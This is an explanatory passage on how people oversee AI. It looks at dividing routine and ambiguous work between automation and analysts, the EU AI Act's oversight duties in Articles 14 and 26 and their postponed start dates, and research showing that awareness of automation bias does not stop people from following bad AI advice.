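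*Humans and Automation*, a review of SOC automation, recommends automating the response to well-understood, less severe threats and leaving ambiguous work to analysts. People may prefer this too. The experts in Faas's workshops disliked checking every answer but were more positive about making sure that borderline cases received a fair grade. This division of work makes sense as long as most of the AI's errors are among the cases that look ambiguous. Some errors will be in other cases, so the team still needs to review a random sample of those. Another drawback of automating routine cases is that analysts lose practice when they stop seeing them.

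### What the EU AI Act asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, people should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, override or disregard it, and intervene, and they should remain alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

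These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how an organisation should verify that they could manage without it. Vicente and Matute add that current legislation doesn't define the criteria for adequate supervision or the competencies overseers need. Mitchell and colleagues raise the more basic objection that such rules barely address whether anyone could realistically follow them at every decision.

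Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had just read that AI can be biased and make mistakes still followed its bad advice almost as often as those who hadn't. An organisation could train its overseers about the bias, give them the power to override the AI and still not know how many of its errors they catch. EU aviation rules already require airports to measure baggage screeners' detection rates and retrain those who fall below a minimum. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act set no comparable minimum for the people who oversee AI.
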